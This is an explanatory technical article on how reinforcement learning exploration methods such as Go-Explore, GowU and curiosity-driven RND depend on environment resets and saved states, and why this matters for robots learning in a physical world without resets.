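# Exploration methods that depend on resets, and learning in a physical world that has none

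## What is a reset, and what kinds do learning agents use?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, observes what happens and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Learning this way takes many trials, and most research gets them by resetting the environment, which means returning it to a starting condition after each trial. A reset takes almost no time or effort in a video game or simulator. In the physical world, a person or a piece of equipment has to do it, and it is impossible after some mistakes because they destroy what would have to be put back.

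### Learning by trial and error

A robot arm is learning to put a cup on a shelf. The cup starts on a table, within reach. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, where the cup is, and whether it is whole. An *action* is a command to the motors, sent, say, ten times a second. The reward is 1 when the cup stands upright on the shelf and 0 otherwise. While it learns, the arm can push the cup out of reach, or knock it to the floor and break it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar simulated task, in which a gripper has to carry a mug to one of four marked places and earns a reward only when the mug is there.

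A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. Most methods count late rewards for less than early ones, by means of a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that the sum an agent tries to make large is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked case. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away counts as 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction will end at each step with probability 1 − γ. At 0.99 that means a horizon of about 100 steps, or ten seconds for the arm.

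An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and the next attempt begins from a fresh starting state. Researchers call tasks without such breaks *continuing tasks*. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as cases where the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it.

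*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, to find out what works. It is hard when the reward is *sparse*, coming only on rare events such as finishing the task. If getting the cup onto the shelf took twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an arm that chose at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success, it would have no reward to learn from. A common remedy is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent gives itself for novelty or surprise. In the simplest form, the agent counts its visits N(s) to each state s and gives itself a reward of 1/√N(s), so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This reward does not account for damage, so the agent gets as much for smashing a cup for the first time as for lifting one for the first time.

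### Four levels of access to an environment

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning includes a reset that is easy to overlook. The quantity to be maximised is an average over starting states drawn from a distribution, usually written ρ, and the theory assumes that the agent can draw a new starting state from ρ at any time. Sharma and colleagues observe that typical implementations do this thousands or millions of times. Drawing from ρ is one of several kinds of reset access, which can be ranked so that each kind includes all those below it.

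In *one unbroken run*, at the bottom of the range, the environment starts once and the agent must then continue from whatever state its actions have led to. If the arm drops the cup behind the table, the next step begins with the cup still there. This is the base case of what Sharma and colleagues call autonomous reinforcement learning and others call reset-free learning, although in practice both names also cover training with a few widely spaced resets.

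With *episode resets*, the agent can return to a start state but cannot choose which one. Each reset draws a new state from ρ, so the cup may be a few centimetres to the left of where it was last time. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) call this "online access" and note that most algorithms are built for it.

*State restore* adds the ability to return to any state the agent has already visited. The program saves a complete copy of the simulator's state and loads it again later. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) uses the formal name "local simulator access" in preference to the older "local planning". Given a saved state in which the gripper holds the cup halfway to the shelf, the arm can practise the second half of the movement a thousand times without repeating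 the first half. It can also try the same action repeatedly from the same state to see how much the results vary. An agent in one unbroken run may never see exactly the same state twice.

The strongest kind of reset can set any state at will, including states the agent has never seen. Theorists call this a generative model or global simulator. It is convenient in proofs but awkward in practice, because somebody has to know which states are possible. For example, Yin and colleagues point out that the agent would need to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically valid, or which images are possible frames of a video game. State restore avoids this problem because it only returns to states that have already occurred, which must be possible.

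What an agent can use depends on where it is running.

| | Game emulator | Physics simulator | Robot with a human helper | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Episode resets | yes | yes | yes, roughly, and at a price | only if it can tidy up by itself |
| State restore | yes, exactly | yes, exactly | no | no |
| Any state at will | in principle, if one can specify a valid state | for poses that physics allows | no | no |

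The simulator columns differ widely from the robot columns. The lecture slides for Stanford's *RL for Robots* answer the question of how the environment gets back to its start in standard training with "Only in simulation!" A helper who puts the cup back on the table restores what matters for the next attempt, but the cup lands a little off its mark, the gripper is slightly more worn and the motors are warmer. Nor can the helper return a cup to the middle of a fall at the speed it had there. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) counts the robot time, wear and human attention that each practice attempt on hardware involves.

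Resets and rescues from outside are called *interventions*, and they don't have to come from a person. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mentions Robot-Trains-Robot, in which one robot teaches a humanoid and provides its resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a scripted routine restores the scene after every success or failure. For tasks that involve delicate contact, the routine starts the robot at the beginning of the hardest phase, such as just before a pin goes into its hole.

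That last arrangement does not fit neatly on the ladder, but it resembles the "μ-resets" that Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. With μ-resets, the learner can start from states drawn from a fixed distribution μ that someone has chosen to cover the state space usefully. This gives it starting points far from the ordinary start, but it cannot choose a particular state to return to. The paper also defines "hybrid resets", which combine μ-resets with state restore.

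Yin and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that most algorithms train as if they were in the real world, using only episode resets, although a simulator's state is usually easy to save and load. Mhammedi and colleagues make the same point and name two exceptions: Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that returns to saved states of Atari games, and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo needs its simulator while it plays, because it searches through possible continuations before each move. An agent that restores states only during training doesn't need the simulator afterwards, and this difference determines whether a robot can use the method.

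### How often the resets come

Between an ordinary simulated episode and a robot left alone for good there is a continuum, and Sharma and colleagues put it on one scale. Let p(· | s, a) be the environment's own rule for what follows when the agent takes action a in state s. They replace it with

p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·)

At each step, with probability ε, somebody resets the world to a new state drawn from the starting distribution. Otherwise, the world continues as usual. The average wait for a reset is therefore 1/ε steps, and when ε = 0 the agent learns in one unbroken run.

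Ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.01 and 0.001 and leaves the agent on its own for a few seconds to a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably step in every few hours to every few days. That corresponds to a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, a thousand times less often, with ε between 0.00001 and 0.000001. For the cup-handling arm, which takes ten actions a second, the ordinary schedule would mean 864 to 8,640 resets a day, so a helper would have to stay in the room. On the sparser schedule, the helper would come as often as every three hours or so, or as rarely as a little less than once a day. EARL, the benchmark of simulated robot tasks that Sharma and colleagues built on this framework, resets every 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

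The formula assumes that resets arrive at random, whatever state the agent is in, but real resets tend to follow a timetable or respond to trouble. The robot benchmark *CRONOS* (2026) includes a rule that resets the scene when an object falls off the table or leaves the robot's workspace, and otherwise lets the robot start its next task with the scene as it is. An agent may also request a reset. Wan and colleagues imagine a house-cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and asks to be put back on its charging dock. In the version that Sharma and colleagues propose for agents that can call for help, each call uses part of a fixed budget, and training stops when the budget runs out. A reset that comes when the agent is stuck is likely to be worth more than one that comes at random, so ε alone does not measure how much help an agent has had.

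There are also two ways to judge an agent that trains with few resets. The first is by how well its final policy performs when deployed from a normal start, and the second is by how much reward it collects over its whole working life, mistakes included. The Stanford slides illustrate the first with a robot chef and the second with a Mars rover. Episode resets blur this distinction because a bad attempt in a simulator has no lasting consequences, whereas a rover may get only one attempt.

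### Reversible environments, irreversible states and traps

How much a missing reset matters depends on whether the agent can get back to earlier states on its own. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call an environment *strongly connected* if, for every pair of states, some policy has a non-zero chance of leading from one to the other. A related and more common term is *ergodic*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain informally that an environment is ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their formal condition is stricter because it covers an agent that is unsure how its environment works. A single return policy must succeed with certainty in every environment the agent still considers possible. The two conditions are equivalent for a finite environment with known rules, and "reversible" can describe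 both.

Whether an agent can reverse a change depends on both the agent and its surroundings. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot widely used as a test problem, cannot stand up again after it falls. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has similar trouble when it flips over. Wan and colleagues fixed this by letting its legs move through a wider range of angles, because they wanted tasks that an agent could in principle learn without resets. If an agent can get permanently stuck in a bad region, no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns.

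An *irreversible state* is one from which the agent cannot return to where it started through its own actions. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that physical machines normally have such states. Most exploration methods at the time assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they could work by simply steering towards rarely visited states. A real machine that did this would usually break before it had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

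Irreversible states differ in severity. A *trap* is an irreversible state or region in which the agent can no longer do what it is meant to do. If the arm pushes the cup beyond its reach, that is a trap for the arm, though a person can undo it in seconds. A broken cup is also a trap, and a person can undo it only by fetching another cup. Completing the task can be irreversible too. If the arm can place the cup on the shelf but cannot take it down again, it cannot repeat the task until someone returns the cup to the table. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the states the best policy visits remain connected to the start, since otherwise every success would call for a reset.

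Reversibility in principle also guarantees only that a way back exists, and an agent early in its training may not know how to find it. A skilled robot arm can recover a cup lying on its side at the edge of a table, but an arm that has only just learned to grip will find this almost impossible.

The reset scale can be used to estimate roughly how much time an agent loses in a trap. If ε is above zero, an intervention eventually frees the agent, after an average of 1/ε steps. The arm that has lost its cup therefore waits about ten seconds on average at ε = 0.01, but nearly 28 hours at ε = 0.000001, and it learns nothing more about putting cups on shelves while it waits.

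## How does Go-Explore use saved states, and what did it achieve?

In November 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores from saved states, with record scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games that learning algorithms had long struggled with. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player hunts for keys and treasure through a maze of rooms, and hundreds of exact actions can separate one reward from the next. Pitfall has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and deducts points for many mishaps, so ordinary agents learn to stand still. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported that the best earlier average on Montezuma's Revenge was 11,347 points. They knew of no algorithm that had scored above zero on Pitfall without a human demonstration.

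### Detachment and derailment

The strongest earlier algorithms gave the agent intrinsic rewards for novelty. Lehman and colleagues suspected that these algorithms suffer from *detachment*, in which the agent loses track of places it has found but not fully explored. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It follows the novelty rewards halfway through the west maze, and then a few random actions take it into the east maze, which it explores completely. It has already collected the rewards in the first half of the west maze, so none remain to guide it back to where it stopped. Its neural network has probably lost the route as well, because training on new experience tends to overwrite old skills. Gradually restoring the rewards would not solve the problem, since the agent could abandon the same place again.

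*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) named a second problem, *derailment*. To discover anything, an agent has to depart from its policy now and then, usually by taking a random action, but it also takes random actions on the way to the place it wants to explore from. If it acts at random 1% of the time, and the route consists of 500 actions that must all be right, it arrives in less than 1% of its attempts (about 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to about 61%, but the agent then takes only one random action in a thousand after it arrives, so it finds hardly anything new there.

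### Building the archive

Go-Explore separates returning to a saved state from exploring beyond it. Its first phase trains no neural network. The program keeps an archive of states, which initially holds only the start of the game. It repeatedly chooses a state from the archive, returns to it, explores from there and records what it finds. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues refined the 2019 version in *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021.

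An Atari game has far too many different screens to store one by one, so the program groups similar ones into *cells*. The 2019 version turned the picture grey, shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels and reduced the brightness to eight levels. Screens that then looked identical belonged to the same cell. The archive grows until the computer runs out of memory if the grouping is too fine, while a grouping that is too coarse makes different places look the same, so the search stops finding anything new. The coarse grouping caused this problem on Pitfall in 2019, where the search stalled at about 22 rooms without collecting any treasure.

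The 2021 version therefore picks the picture size and number of brightness levels for each game, and revises them as the search goes on. It takes a sample of recent frames and looks for the settings that maximise

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the sample falls into and T is the number wanted. H is the entropy of the frames' distribution over the cells, scaled so that a perfectly even spread gives 1. Settings score well if they produce about the right number of cells and no cell takes most of the frames.

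Next, the program draws a cell at random, favouring the less familiar ones. In the 2021 version a cell's weight is

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C counts the rounds of exploration that have passed through the cell. A cell that 3 rounds have reached has a weight of 0.5, and one that 99 rounds have reached has a weight of 0.1. No weight ever falls to zero, so the search cannot detach from a place for good. The formula is almost the same as the simple novelty reward 1/√N(s). With a novelty reward, however, the agent still has to learn how to get back to the rarely visited states, whereas Go-Explore uses the number to choose a starting point and goes there at once.

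Go-Explore returns to a saved state by loading it into the emulator. Each archive entry contains the emulator's saved state, the list of actions that led to it, the length of that list and the score so far. The program could also return by replaying the actions, because an Atari game without added randomness always responds to the same actions in the same way, but loading the state takes far fewer frames. In the 2019 experiments, runs that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took 640 million frames on average, and Ecoffet and colleagues calculate that replaying would have required 33 billion, about 50 times as many. The saving grows with distance from the start. With a more informative kind of cell, the search needed about one twenty-fifth as many frames as replaying to reach the end of level 1, and less than one two-hundredth as many to reach the end of level 11.

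From the restored state, the program takes 100 random actions, each lasting four frames, for a total of about seven seconds of game time. At each step it repeats the previous action with a probability of 95%. Without this repetition, the character would mostly jitter on the spot, because steps left and right would soon cancel out.

Finally, the program adds every new cell to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry, including the saved state. Death barely sets the search back. The round stops when the episode ends, the fatal action adds no cell to the archive, and the next round starts from a saved state in which the character is alive.

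### The backward algorithm

The first phase produces a list of actions that earns a high score as long as the game responds exactly as it did before. If the game starts a few frames late, the enemies are in different places and the list fails. To catch this memorisation, researchers test Atari agents with *sticky actions*, where at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose.

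Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which turns the list into a policy that reacts to what is on the screen. This phase uses the *backward algorithm*, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018 as a way to learn Montezuma's Revenge from one human demonstration. Go-Explore takes its demonstrations from its archive instead.

Suppose a demonstration takes 1,000 actions and ends with a treasure. Training first places the agent near the end, say at action 990, and runs Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, from there with sticky actions switched on. With the treasure only ten actions away, the agent soon finds it by trial and error. Once it does as well as the demonstration often enough, the starting point moves back to action 980. The agent already knows how to finish from 990, so it has only a short new stretch to learn. This continues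 until it can play from the beginning of the game.

The second phase depends on saved states as much as the first, and only the finished policy can play without them. The program starts every practice attempt by loading a saved state from partway through a game, at a point the agent cannot yet reach by playing.

That policy only has to match the demonstration's score, so it can drop detours and sometimes scores much higher. But only 40% of attempts on Montezuma's Revenge with a single demonstration succeeded in 2019. When Ecoffet and colleagues used ten demonstrations at once, all five attempts succeeded. The second phase took an average of 4.35 billion frames, more than three times as many as a single exploration run.

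### Scores on Atari and on a simulated shelf

In the 2021 tests, which used sticky actions, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall, it averaged 6,954, compared with an earlier best of 0 and a human average of 6,463. It also beat the average human on nine other games that researchers considered hard to explore or on which the best algorithms still scored below people.

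These scores come from cells made of shrunken screens. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by room, position and similar facts about the game, the averages rose to 1,731,645 and 102,571. The human record on Montezuma's Revenge at the time was 1.2 million. The method's performance therefore depends heavily on which states it treats as the same, and a person who knows the game can improve it a great deal by choosing how to group them.

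The zero on Pitfall leaves out algorithms that researchers had tested only without sticky actions. One of these, Agent57, a curiosity-based algorithm from about the same time, scored 18,756 on Pitfall but only 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore also needed 30 billion frames of practice for most games, or about 16 years of continuous play, across ten exploration runs and the second phase.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the target shelf. A cell recorded roughly where the gripper was, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, how far the door and latch had moved. From each restored state, the arm made 30 random movements over 2.4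 seconds.

Exploration found a way to fill every shelf within 20 million frames. The second phase then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. Two other methods attempted the same task without state restore:

- PPO alone, with no special means of exploring, did not find a single reward in a billion frames.
- PPO with a novelty reward of 1/√n, based on the same cells, found no reward either. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used, it had reached only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore had. It went on to two billion frames without success.

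The second comparison is more informative because both methods used the same cells and nearly the same formula for novelty. It also gives some evidence of derailment. In all 20 novelty-reward runs that Ecoffet and colleagues analysed, the arm discovered how to grasp the object. But in 18 of them, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though grasping earned some of the highest novelty rewards. The arm had found how to grasp the object but could not reliably get back to doing so. The comparison isn't a pure test of restoring states, because the novelty-reward agent was also training a neural network as it explored and Go-Explore was not.

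The novelty-reward agent did have ordinary episode resets, which it needed because the arm occasionally pushed the object out of reach. A limit of 300 steps, or 24 seconds, ended each attempt so that the agent would not waste much training time stuck.

### Irpan's objections and the replies

In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, written on the day of the announcement, before a full paper was available, the researcher Alex Irpan questioned what the scores meant. He liked the reasoning about detachment and had only mild reservations about the cells. His main complaint was that Go-Explore had solved an easier problem than other researchers were working on.

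Part of the complaint was that Go-Explore and the previous record holder had been tested under different conditions. Random Network Distillation (RND), a curiosity method, had been tested with sticky actions, while the Uber team had tested Go-Explore only with a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start of the game. Irpan expected this to be easy to fix, and on December 12, Lehman and colleagues reported new policies trained and tested with sticky actions. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 35,410 to 33,836 without game-specific cells, and from 469,209 to 281,264 with them. Both new averages were still far above RND's 11,347.

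Irpan cared more about the training. Exploration needed either a deterministic game or the ability to start from any saved state, and the backward algorithm used for training needed that ability too. He cited a 2018 result by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues on simulated robots, where a wider range of starting states improved performance more than almost any change of algorithm. On that evidence, a method that chooses its starting states has a large advantage over one that always starts from the beginning, regardless of how good its ideas about exploration are.

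In their reply, Lehman and colleagues distinguished two problems. In the first, only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. How it was trained doesn't matter, so they saw no reason not to use a simulator's features when one is available. In the second, which includes learning directly in the real world, the agent faces randomness throughout training. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two, and acknowledged that RND still held the record on the version with randomness in training. They also expected that a policy trained to return to chosen states could replace restoring saved ones, and later built a version of Go-Explore that does this.

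This is largely a disagreement about what Montezuma's Revenge is for. Irpan sees chess as a challenge that a program may meet by any means. He counted Montezuma's Revenge among the benchmarks that researchers deliberately make harder by ignoring some of what they know, so that the resulting methods will work elsewhere. His view is stronger when the goal is learning without resets, because a high score from a method that restores states shows that good behaviour exists and that a policy can learn it, but not that an agent without saved states could have found it.

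His last objection was to the two-phase design itself. An archer might have two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and one with a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air, a search will find the exact shot that hits the tiny bullseye. In strong, unpredictable wind, the archer should aim at the wide one, but the second phase would still be trying to learn the shot at the tiny one, which the wind has made impossible.

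Ecoffet and colleagues described a similar difficulty in 2019, the *busy-highway problem*. A robot can run across a highway or take a longer route over a bridge. If the highway has ten lanes and the robot has an even chance of surviving each one, it would get across about once in a thousand attempts. A search that saves its state after every lane needs only about 20 tries, two per lane. It then selects the highway because that route is shorter than the bridge, even though no policy could follow it safely.

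The Go-Explore paper suggests giving the second phase more demonstrations, some of which might use the bridge, or repeating the exploration under different random conditions to see which routes are reliable. It also reports that the problem did not seriously hinder its experiments. That result may not carry over to tasks other than Atari games. The games were designed for people, who press buttons slightly early or late, so a route that works only with perfect timing usually has a more forgiving alternative nearby.

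### GowU, a successor from 2026

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) extends Go-Explore with an algorithm called GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty). GowU keeps the two phases but replaces the archive of cells with a population of *particles*, each playing its own copy of the game. For Atari, it uses four groups of 32 particles.

On Montezuma's Revenge, each particle plays for 5 to 15 steps. If it doesn't lose a life, the program saves its state and links it to the state it came from, gradually building a tree of saved states. In each group, the program then picks the surviving particle with the highest score so far as the winner. If several are tied, as they usually are when rewards are sparse, it picks the one in the least familiar state.

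GowU uses RND, the curiosity method that held the record before Go-Explore, to measure how unfamiliar a state is. In RND, one neural network learns to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. It predicts poorly on screens unlike those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that a state is new. GowU uses this error only to rank the particles, so no agent has to learn to seek it out.

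The program replaces the dead particles with clones of the winner by loading the winner's saved state into their copies of the game. After 10 to 20 rounds, it moves the whole group to the winner's state. If a group's best score falls behind the leading group's, that group jumps to the leader's state.

Sometimes every particle in a group dies in the same round. They may have been in what Mhammedi and Cohan call a *doom* state, in which the player is still alive but will die whatever it does, for example because it is already falling from too great a height. The program therefore sends each particle back to an ancestor in the tree, a random number of generations earlier. The limit is 3 generations on Montezuma's Revenge, 4 on Pitfall, 12 on Venture, and 20 (up to 80 steps) in simulated robot tasks.

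Each exploration run on Atari lasted 400 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best routes averaged 98,753 points, compared with 24,758 for Go-Explore's exploration phase after two billion frames. A version of the backward algorithm, which also restores saved states, then produced the final policies. The table gives average scores with sticky actions and without game-specific cells.

| Game | Best before Go-Explore | Go-Explore, 2021 | GowU, 2026 |
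|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 182,672 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 97,980 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 2,281 | 5,190 |

Curiosity methods had also improved. BYOL-Hindsight, the strongest that Mhammedi and Cohan list for Pitfall, doesn't restore states, yet it scored about 16,200 on that game with sticky actions, more than twice Go-Explore's result. On Montezuma's Revenge it reached only about 14,500. Progress on these games is therefore possible without restoring states, but GowU has a large lead on all three.

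GowU also had help that isn't apparent from its scores. It used a hand-specified definition of death, which on Pitfall included any loss of points. Pitfall's twenty-minute time limit was switched off during exploration, but not in the final test. Some of the best policies on Montezuma's Revenge gain points by waiting near the first room for a key to reappear, which the game allows.

Unlike Go-Explore, GowU explores with sticky actions. Irpan had asked for a method that trains with sticky actions throughout and has no control over its starting state, and GowU meets only the first condition. Randomness during exploration also doesn't remove the archery problem, because a particle that survives a risky move by luck can still become the winner, which the program then clones.

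The same algorithm solved four simulated robot tasks from camera images. In three of them, a robotic hand had to hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball to a target. It first succeeded after an average of about 26,000 frames with the hammer, 218,000 with the door and 246,000 with the ball. The final policies succeeded in 99.9%, 96.4% and 93.9% of attempts, respectively. During exploration, the hand received a reward for first touching the right object, in addition to the task reward, and counted as dead if it lost contact.

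The fourth task used the four-legged Ant. Wan and colleagues altered its legs so that it could recover from a flip. GowU instead treats a flip as a death and loads an earlier or more promising state. Exploration took about 10 million frames on average to reach the goal of a large maze, and the final policies reached it in 86.3% of attempts.

Mhammedi and Cohan then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered on Montezuma's Revenge. When the program chose winners at random from the survivors, it never completed the first level. But replacing the particles' learned behaviour with a single random action, mostly held for a whole round, worked just as well. Most of GowU's success in exploring therefore comes from choosing which saved states to continue from.

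### The jobs that state restore does

In these two methods, loading a saved state does at least six different jobs:

- It replaces the journey back to a distant state, which saves most of the frames that replaying would use.
- It makes the return exact, so that random actions and imperfect skills cannot derail the agent on the way.
- It preserves lucky progress. A difficult sequence has to succeed only once before the search can build on it, even if the agent could not repeat it.
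- It undoes death and other irreversible mistakes. In GowU, it also takes the search back to a point before the mistake became unavoidable.
- It copies one promising situation to many players, so that they can try different continuations from exactly the same point.
- It provides the starting points for the backward algorithm, which places the agent just before the part of the task it has yet to learn.

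## Do curiosity methods that never save a state also depend on resets?

RND and similar curiosity methods never load a saved state, but they do depend on a weaker kind of reset, the episode reset, which starts the game again from the beginning when the character loses its last life. The novelty-reward agent in Go-Explore's shelf task also needed episode resets. An episode reset undoes death, which is one of the things saved states do for Go-Explore, and this affects how much risk a curious agent learns to take.

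### Formulas for curiosity

The simple novelty reward 1/√N(s) is hard to use in a video game because hardly any screen appears twice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded surprise instead. A neural network predicts what will follow each action, and the agent's reward grows with the error in that prediction. Situations the agent has practised become predictable and no longer give a reward.

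Predicting every pixel would cause trouble, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze would never run out of errors. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained another network to reduce each screen s to a list of numbers, φ(s). The numbers for two successive screens have to reveal which action the agent took between them. Leaves that the agent cannot affect are no help with this, so nothing in the training makes the network include them. The reward is

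r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the new screen, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the correct answer and η is a scaling factor. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the prediction was (0.2, 0.5) when the answer was (0.6, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so with η = 1 the agent earns 0.125. Once practice has improved the prediction to (0.5, 0.3), it earns only 0.01.

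Pathak and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze based on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. From the hardest starting point, a perfect player needed about 350 steps to reach it. The learning algorithm never found the vest without curiosity, but with curiosity it achieved a perfect score in about two-thirds of its training runs. Each attempt ended after at most 2,100 steps, and twenty parallel workers collected the experience.

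Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Agents using features learned by Pathak and colleagues' method scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

Randomness is a weakness of this method. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to random channels, learning slowed drastically. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided the problem by changing what the network has to predict. RND's bonus is

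i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the current screen, f is the fixed random network and f̂ is the second network, which learns to copy it. The correct answer depends only on the screen, so a random event cannot make it unpredictable. In a comparison on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, RND averaged 8,152 points and a prediction-error method averaged 400. The prediction-error agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict which side of the boundary it would land on.

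### "Death is not the end"

Atari training normally includes an end-of-episode signal, which makes the learning algorithm count no reward beyond that point. The last step before death is then worth only its own reward, r. If the signal is missing, the step is worth

r + γV(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the value of the start state, to which the game returns.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it reveals how to play. Even without a curiosity reward, an agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive will score well at Breakout, in which the player must keep a ball from getting past a paddle. If the rewards are negative, the agent learns to end the episode as fast as it can.

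Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) had to deal with the same effect in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. Their bonus is α(β − C), where α is a positive scaling factor and C, between 0 and 1, is high when the agent could have reached the current screen in a few steps from one it remembers. With β = 0.5, the agent gets a negative bonus in familiar places, so it can get a higher total by ending the episode early. They found that β = 0.5 worked well when all episodes had the same length. When the length could vary, they preferred β = 1, which never makes the bonus negative.

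Without the signal, death is "just another transition", as Burda and colleagues put it, and the agent avoids it only if it leads somewhere boring. The game still restarts as before, but the agent now values a death as much as the fresh game that follows it.

The RND paper defends this with the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably get a game over, but she would lose only the time it takes to replay familiar parts. Burda and colleagues argue that if she counted a game over as the end of all future discoveries, she might become far too cautious.

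RND treats the game's points differently from novelty. If the count of points continued past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again indefinitely. RND therefore learns two values and adds them. The value for points stops at game over, while the value for novelty continues into the next game.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on Montezuma's Revenge with agents that received only the curiosity bonus. Agents whose curiosity return continued past game over found more rooms than agents whose return stopped there. In the best setting, with a discount factor of 0.999, one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. The advantage was smaller when the agents also received the game's points. Agents whose curiosity return continued still explored more rooms, but both groups had about the same average score.

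### A risky jump

A small example shows how the accounting changes behaviour. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a gap. If it jumps, it has a 0.2 chance of reaching a new area with novelty worth 10, and otherwise it dies. If it stays, it can expect novelty worth 3. A restart is worth 2, because there is still something to discover near the beginning of the game.

If the algorithm counts death as final, the jump is worth

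0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

and the agent stays. If the algorithm counts death as a restart, the jump is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

and the agent jumps. In a game, 3.6 is the right answer, since a new game really does begin.

Now suppose the agent controls a robot and a failed jump wrecks it. The jump is worth 2 and staying is worth 3, but an agent trained with restarts still values the jump at 3.6, so it will jump, with an 80% chance of destroying the robot. With a restart worth 2, jumping is better than staying whenever the chance of success is above 12.5%, but if failure is permanent, the chance has to be above 30%.

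Restarting without penalty does not get an agent past every obstacle, because the agent has to succeed sometimes to learn that the jump is worth 10. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, and it usually got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the first level. Crossing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent kept falling in, so it got no information that anything lay beyond the pit. Go-Explore could have saved its progress partway through such a sequence.

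### Does a boring start keep the agent safe?

One counterargument is that curious agents learn to avoid death anyway, as Burda and colleagues observed in the large-scale study. Death returns the agent to the beginning of the game, which it has seen so often that it can predict it. In Breakout, for instance, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Pathak and colleagues' agent likewise learned to kill or dodge enemies in Super Mario Bros. without any reward for doing so. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and runs out of new things to predict.

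The jump example gives the same result. As the start becomes familiar, the value of a restart falls. Once it drops below 1.25, jumping is worth less than staying, even if the algorithm counts death as a restart.

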